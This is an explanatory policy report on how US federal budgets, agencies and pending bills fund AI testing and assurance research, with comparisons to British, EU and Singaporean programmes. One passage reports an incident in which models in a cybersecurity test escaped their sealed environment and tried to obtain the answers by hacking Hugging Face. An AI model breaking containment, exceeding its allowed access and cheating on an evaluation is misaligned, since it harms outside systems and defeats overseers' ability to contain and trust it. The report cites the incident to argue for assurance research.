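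Suppose a group at NIST wants $5 million to study how to test agents whose tools change from day to day. The group first has to persuade NIST's managers to include the project in the agency's budget request. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, then reviews the request, and OMB, the White House budget office, reviews it next. Any of them can remove the project. These discussions are private, so outsiders seldom learn what testing research an agency wanted and didn't get.

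The president's budget is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $67.4 billion for the departments and agencies in the bill that covers NIST and NSF, 18% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate's appropriations committee proposed $83.0 billion in its bill.

A subject can also lose funding while remaining a priority. The fiscal 2027 budget request for NSF would concentrate the agency's resources on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission, but cut its total from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding. A field that now receives 10% of NSF's budget would need 22% of the smaller one to keep the same funding.

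Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized, and it can also fund work that has no authorizing law of its own. For example, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, for fiscal 2026, although a bill to establish the centre in law was still in committee in June 2026.

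The NIST group therefore depends mostly on the appropriation, which is often late. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the president did not sign the law that funds NIST and NSF until 23 January 2026. The House had passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. A project can thus wait months even when few members oppose the final bill. Until a full-year law passes, agencies usually operate under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends the previous year's spending and generally doesn't allow new programmes. The current resolution expires on 11 December 2026.

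Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, but "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend much less on that expansion and still follow the instruction.

After Congress provides the money, OMB controls when agencies can use it, and the agencies decide how to divide whatever Congress did not assign. Stand Up for Science describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay research money, redirect it or fail to spend it. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would require agencies to submit more reports on their spending plans and to announce funding opportunities on time.

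When an agency funds outside researchers, it publishes a call for proposals. It may first issue a request for information, which asks researchers what they could do but offers no money, and it can drop the idea after reading the answers. DARPA (2026) issued one on 1 June for AI Forge, its joint programme with NSF, and gave universities three weeks to respond. A call for proposals followed. According to Granted AI, a website that lists grants, the awards range from $750,000 to $3 million and the deadline is 24 August, 12 weeks after the request for information.

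Reviewers may prefer other projects, perhaps because a new AI method looks more exciting than a study of how often to repeat a test. A university that wins an award also keeps part of it for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. If its rate is 50% of direct research costs, a $750,000 award leaves $500,000 for salaries, computing and test participants. The administration has proposed new rules on federal grants, and the Senate draft would keep the indirect rates that universities negotiated for fiscal 2024.

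### What NIST and NSF pay for

NIST is well suited to research on testing methods because measurement is its main job. Its own scientists do much of the work, including the statistical guidance on benchmarks, while CAISI tests particular models and works with the companies that make them. The $55 million minimum for AI is about 3% of NIST's total for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, puts at $1.85 billion. That minimum covers AI research and measurement together, so it doesn't show how much goes to repeated runs, validity or recovery after faults.

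CAISI's $10 million is small for the work officials expect the center to do. If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, the full amount would pay for 25 specialists for a year and leave nothing for computing.

The proposals for fiscal 2027 are hard to compare with the 2026 total. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The House bill would give $725 million to NIST's research and measurement programmes, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House figure leaves out community projects, which members of Congress choose for their own states and districts, and other parts of NIST such as its support for small manufacturers. NIST's total could therefore fall because there are fewer community projects, with no cut to AI testing,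 or hold steady while funding for AI testing shrinks.

NSF pays for research at universities. Its figures show how far apart the participants in one budget can be:

| Stage | Date | Amount for NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Law for fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | $8.75 billion |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $3.96 billion |
| House committee's bill | May 2026 | $7 billion |
| Senate committee's draft | November 2026 | $8.83 billion |

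The two committees rejected most of the proposed cut but still have to agree with each other. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) printed the Senate text on 12 November as a draft for its own use.

NSF's budget has no obvious separate category for AI testing. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) treats AI as an agency-wide investment. The mathematics directorate might fund a project on rare failures, computer science one on attacks, and social science one on how people use chatbots. Adding up everything labelled "AI" would include work on building better models and miss some measurement work without that label.

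The administration's request proposed eliminating NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. Many of the ideas about constructs and validity that AI testers have borrowed come from those fields, so NSF could increase its spending on AI and still lose some of the researchers best able to say what a benchmark measures. According to Stand Up for Science, the Senate committee explicitly rejected the elimination, while the House committee did not address it.

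### What Energy and Defense pay for

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It can test models on a scale that few universities can afford, and its laboratories can do classified work on subjects such as nuclear weapons. Congress gave the department's Office of Science about $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, but that money covers many fields, including particle physics and materials science.

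The department also has a central role in the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to speed up science with AI. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, faced questions about cuts at a July hearing and said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledged $5 billion is for using AI in research. Some of it may pay for checking whether the AI's results are right, but the total doesn't show how much.

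The Defense Department funds research on testing methods through DARPA, its agency for high-risk research. DARPA's AI Quantified programme (AIQ) is looking for mathematics that could guarantee what an AI system can and can't do, first on individual problems and then on whole classes of problems. If it succeeds, testers could tell in advance which untested questions a benchmark result covers. This is harder than estimating an average score, and the chance of failure is high enough that a company might not pay for the research.

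AI Forge is closer to practical testing. DARPA wants it to produce AI that is more reliable and predictable where the stakes are high. The original agenda had three research areas. GovSignals' website for the programme's participants, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds AI assurance as a fourth.

Most of the department's other testing takes place inside the programmes that buy equipment. Defence budgets combine research, development, test and evaluation in one category. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives the F-35 fighter $2.9 billion in that category. That figure doesn't show how much would go to testing, let alone to testing software that learns. The whole Senate defence bill comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, so even a large programme on AI testing could be invisible in its totals.

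### What four bills would have NIST do

Several members of Congress want to give NIST's work on AI testing a firmer legal basis. Three bills and one discussion draft take different approaches:

| Proposal | Main testing work for NIST | Step and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Evaluate models for security risks, by agreement with their developers | Approved by the House Science Committee, 25 June 2026 |
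| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Develop and check testing methods, and run shared test facilities with the Department of Energy | Introduced in the Senate, 26 February 2026 |
| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | Run a pilot that uses test facilities to develop measurement standards | Introduced in the Senate, 7 May 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Develop testing methods, and license private auditors of the most capable models | Discussion draft, 2 June 2026 |

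Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 for a renamed Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI). That is twice the maximum CAISI could receive for fiscal 2026, though appropriators could provide less than the authorized amount. The centre would close five years after the bill became law. If the bill were enacted in January 2027, the centre would close about a third of the way through fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

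Under the bill, the centre would support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards for reliability, robustness and interpretability, and run a research programme on measuring what AI systems can and can't do. But most of its duties concern systems with national or economic security implications, which might not include a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The centre could not regulate anyone. It could choose to publish its evaluations, but would need a company's consent to disclose information the company had provided. This could encourage companies to share more, but it could also make some results impossible for outsiders to check.

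The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously without settling the amount of funding. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He acknowledged, according to Roll Call, that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". A second amendment, also withdrawn, would have removed a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules. Extra money would help less if the centre could not offer enough specialists a competitive salary.

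S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), fits the needs of a public office better. It would have the centre catalogue existing metrics, test whether they work, and produce resources that federal agencies can use for their own evaluations. Within a year, NIST and the Department of Energy would set up a shared programme of test facilities. They would have to make tests automated and reproducible where practicable, look for ways to reduce the computing each test needs, and design versions for high, medium and low amounts of computing. A small office could then use the version that needs the least computing.

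The bill's provisions on the centre and the test facilities do not authorize a specific sum. The bill would also require NIST to reimburse the Department of Energy for the use of its computers, unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the requirement, and would bar NIST from using the Department of Energy's money. Without a waiver, NIST might be allowed to use a supercomputer but be unable to pay for the time. The programme would end after seven years, which is long enough to repeat tests as models change.

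The narrower TEST AI Act would have NIST develop measurement standards through a pilot programme. The U.S. Senate (2025) text defines the test facilities as places for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing, which is close to the research this field lacks. As an authorizing bill, it would still leave NIST dependent on appropriators for the money.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would provide the most money and assign the most duties. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The centre would have 27 listed duties, from testing the efficacy of existing metrics to examining supply chains for computer chips. The same money would also pay for handling incident reports from developers and licensing the organisations that audit them. An even split would leave less than $4 million a year for each duty,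 and the audits would probably take much more than an equal share.

The draft would also let the centre charge fees to auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The centre could spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, so this income would continue if the budget were late. But the fees could be used only to cover the cost of its work under the act, and the centre would depend on the companies it oversees for part of its funding. Its authority would end after three years, when a long study of agents in use might only be starting to produce results.

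The draft would also override many state laws on AI, according to Roll Call, so members who support better testing may still vote against it. For a benefits office, S. 3952 has the most useful list of duties, but H.R. 9363 had advanced furthest by June. Neither bill would do much unless Congress also appropriated money to carry it out.

### Whether the public should pay

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their sealed environment and tried to get the answers by hacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow for Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the incident to argue for public funding of what it calls assurance science, research into how to find and manage risks in AI systems.

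Dorshow argues that assurance is a collective good, so a company that paid for it would gain little advantage over its rivals. Market pressure, rivalry between executives and competition between countries all push companies towards capability. Dorshow also argues that the research is so hard that even a willing company may make too little progress. Engineers can't open the model, find the line of code that caused the break-in and correct it.

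The first part of the argument describes a standard market failure, and it is strongest for methods that anyone can copy. The second part needs more support, because difficulty alone doesn't show that the government should pay. Companies take on hard research when they expect to profit from it, and a public grant doesn't make the mathematics easier. Difficulty strengthens the case for public funding when it makes the returns so distant or uncertain that private investors give up.

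Dorshow points to the National Institutes of Health, whose research spending increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment, and to the Human Genome Project, which produced data that later researchers could build on. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A biologist can buy cells and sequence their DNA without a drug company's permission, but a university team can't examine a private model's parameters unless the developer agrees, and the developer can withdraw the model halfway through the study.

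The main objection to public funding is that companies already have the models, the computing and many of the best researchers. This is a strong objection to paying universities to compete with companies in training the largest models, but a weaker one to funding testing, much of which needs little computing. The comparison of 53 models used 1,050 hours of computing, which at $5 an hour would cost $5,250, far less than the researchers' salaries. The medical trial of chatbots mainly needed members of the public, and companies have no special advantage in finding them.

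Public money can also buy some of the resources universities lack. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June to make it permanent. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies. Shared computing helps researchers study models that anyone can download, but to support research on private models, a funder also needs an agreement with the developer.

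The other objection is that public grants are slow. An idea that enters the budget process this winter is unlikely to receive new money before October 2027, and a study may then take two or three years. Results about one version of a model could be obsolete by the time they are published. The delay is a good reason not to spend grants on ranking current products, but it matters less for research on methods, since a formula for the number of runs a test needs still applies when a company releases a new model. Funders can also move faster when they already have the money, as the 12-week timetable for AI Forge shows.

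Dorshow's organisation supports the Reliable AI Research Act (S. 3336) as a first step. Senators introduced the bill in December 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, lists it as still in committee. Philanthropists fund some of this research in the meantime, but Dorshow considers their funding too small and too narrow. There is a good case for public funding when the results will be open and no single company can profit from them, but a company that needs the answer to sell its own product should normally pay for the research itself.

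### How Britain, the EU and Singapore pay

Other governments have set aside money specifically for testing or safety, which makes their spending easier to identify than most of the American budget:

| Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in July 2025, and £27 million by February 2026 | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with access to cloud computing |
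| EU and member states, testing and experimentation facilities | More than €220 million over five years from 2023 | Shared facilities where companies test products for health, farming, manufacturing and cities |
| EU AI Office, technical assistance on AI safety | €9.08 million, offered in 2025 | Contracts to supply specified tests and tools for risks from general-purpose models |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million from 2022 | One national research centre, based at Nanyang Technological University |

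The British programme gives grants to researchers in several countries, and companies including OpenAI have added to the government's money. Their involvement may help researchers get access to models, but the funder must keep contributors from influencing which results appear. The programme concentrates on keeping advanced AI under human control. The institute has also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on how AI affects wider systems such as health care and finance, a topic closer to the concerns of a public service.

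At the European facilities, by contrast, a company that makes a medical device can test it under realistic conditions at a hospital site in the network. This helps the company, but testing one product doesn't necessarily improve the methods for testing others. The EU also funds methods through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Applicants usually need at least three independent organisations from three countries. That requirement spreads expertise and makes it easier to repeat a study in several languages, but assembling the team takes time. The AI Office's contracts are more direct, because the office specifies what it wants and a supplier delivers it, which suits a known test better than an open question.

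Singapore concentrated its early funding in the Digital Trust Centre, which the government later made the country's AI safety institute. A small country can build a skilled team this way, but it then depends heavily on that team's choice of problems. In January 2026, Singapore also announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. Like NSF's total, that figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how much will go to research on validity, reliability and resilience.

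These sums cover different periods and pay for different things, so a larger sum doesn't prove that a country gets more research on reliability. The British grants, which include computing, seem the best fit for developing new testing methods. The European facilities would be a good place to try those methods on real products.

### Judging a proposal

Suppose a funder has $900,000 and receives a proposal to study how often AI agents in public offices fail when their databases change. The researchers want to develop a test that an office could run in a day.

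The funder should first ask how the researchers will get access to the models. A general statement that they will use "leading systems" isn't enough. If they plan to use a hosted model, they need the provider's written agreement on how long the version will stay available, what records they can keep and whether they will see the model's internals. A model they can download is safer for a long project, because nobody can change it during the study. The best plan may use both, with the downloadable model to develop the test and a hosted one to check that the test works on the systems offices buy.

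The proposal should also name a decision that the results will inform. "Improving trust in AI" could describe almost any project. It would be better for a benefits office to agree beforehand to let the agent update claims without review only if the agent leaves no more than 1 in 1,000 files wrong after a fault. If the office would launch the agent regardless of the results, the study can't improve that decision.

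A funder can roughly estimate what a study is worth before awarding a grant. If a bad launch would cost $6 million to fix and the study has a 20% chance of preventing one, the study is worth about $1.2 million to the office launching the system, which is more than the grant. At a 10% chance, it is worth $600,000, which is less than the grant, so the funder would need to expect benefits for other offices too. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down lets a reviewer challenge them.

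Replication needs its own budget line. Many results in this field come from one benchmark, one family of models or one piece of supporting software. The researchers could set aside $150,000 for a second team to run the finished test in another office, on a model from a different developer. The second team should work from the written instructions without help from the first. If it can't get the test to run, other offices probably won't be able to either. The two teams should agree in advance how close their results have to be, since chance alone will cause some difference.

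The funder should make publication a condition of the grant. The researchers should publish the test's code, the settings, the scoring rules and the result of every run, including failures. Claimants' records have to stay private, and the researchers may need to keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They can publish invented examples of the same kind instead, and let other researchers apply to use the secret questions. A company that provides a model can reasonably ask for time to fix a security flaw before the results appear, but it should not be able to stop publication because its model did badly.
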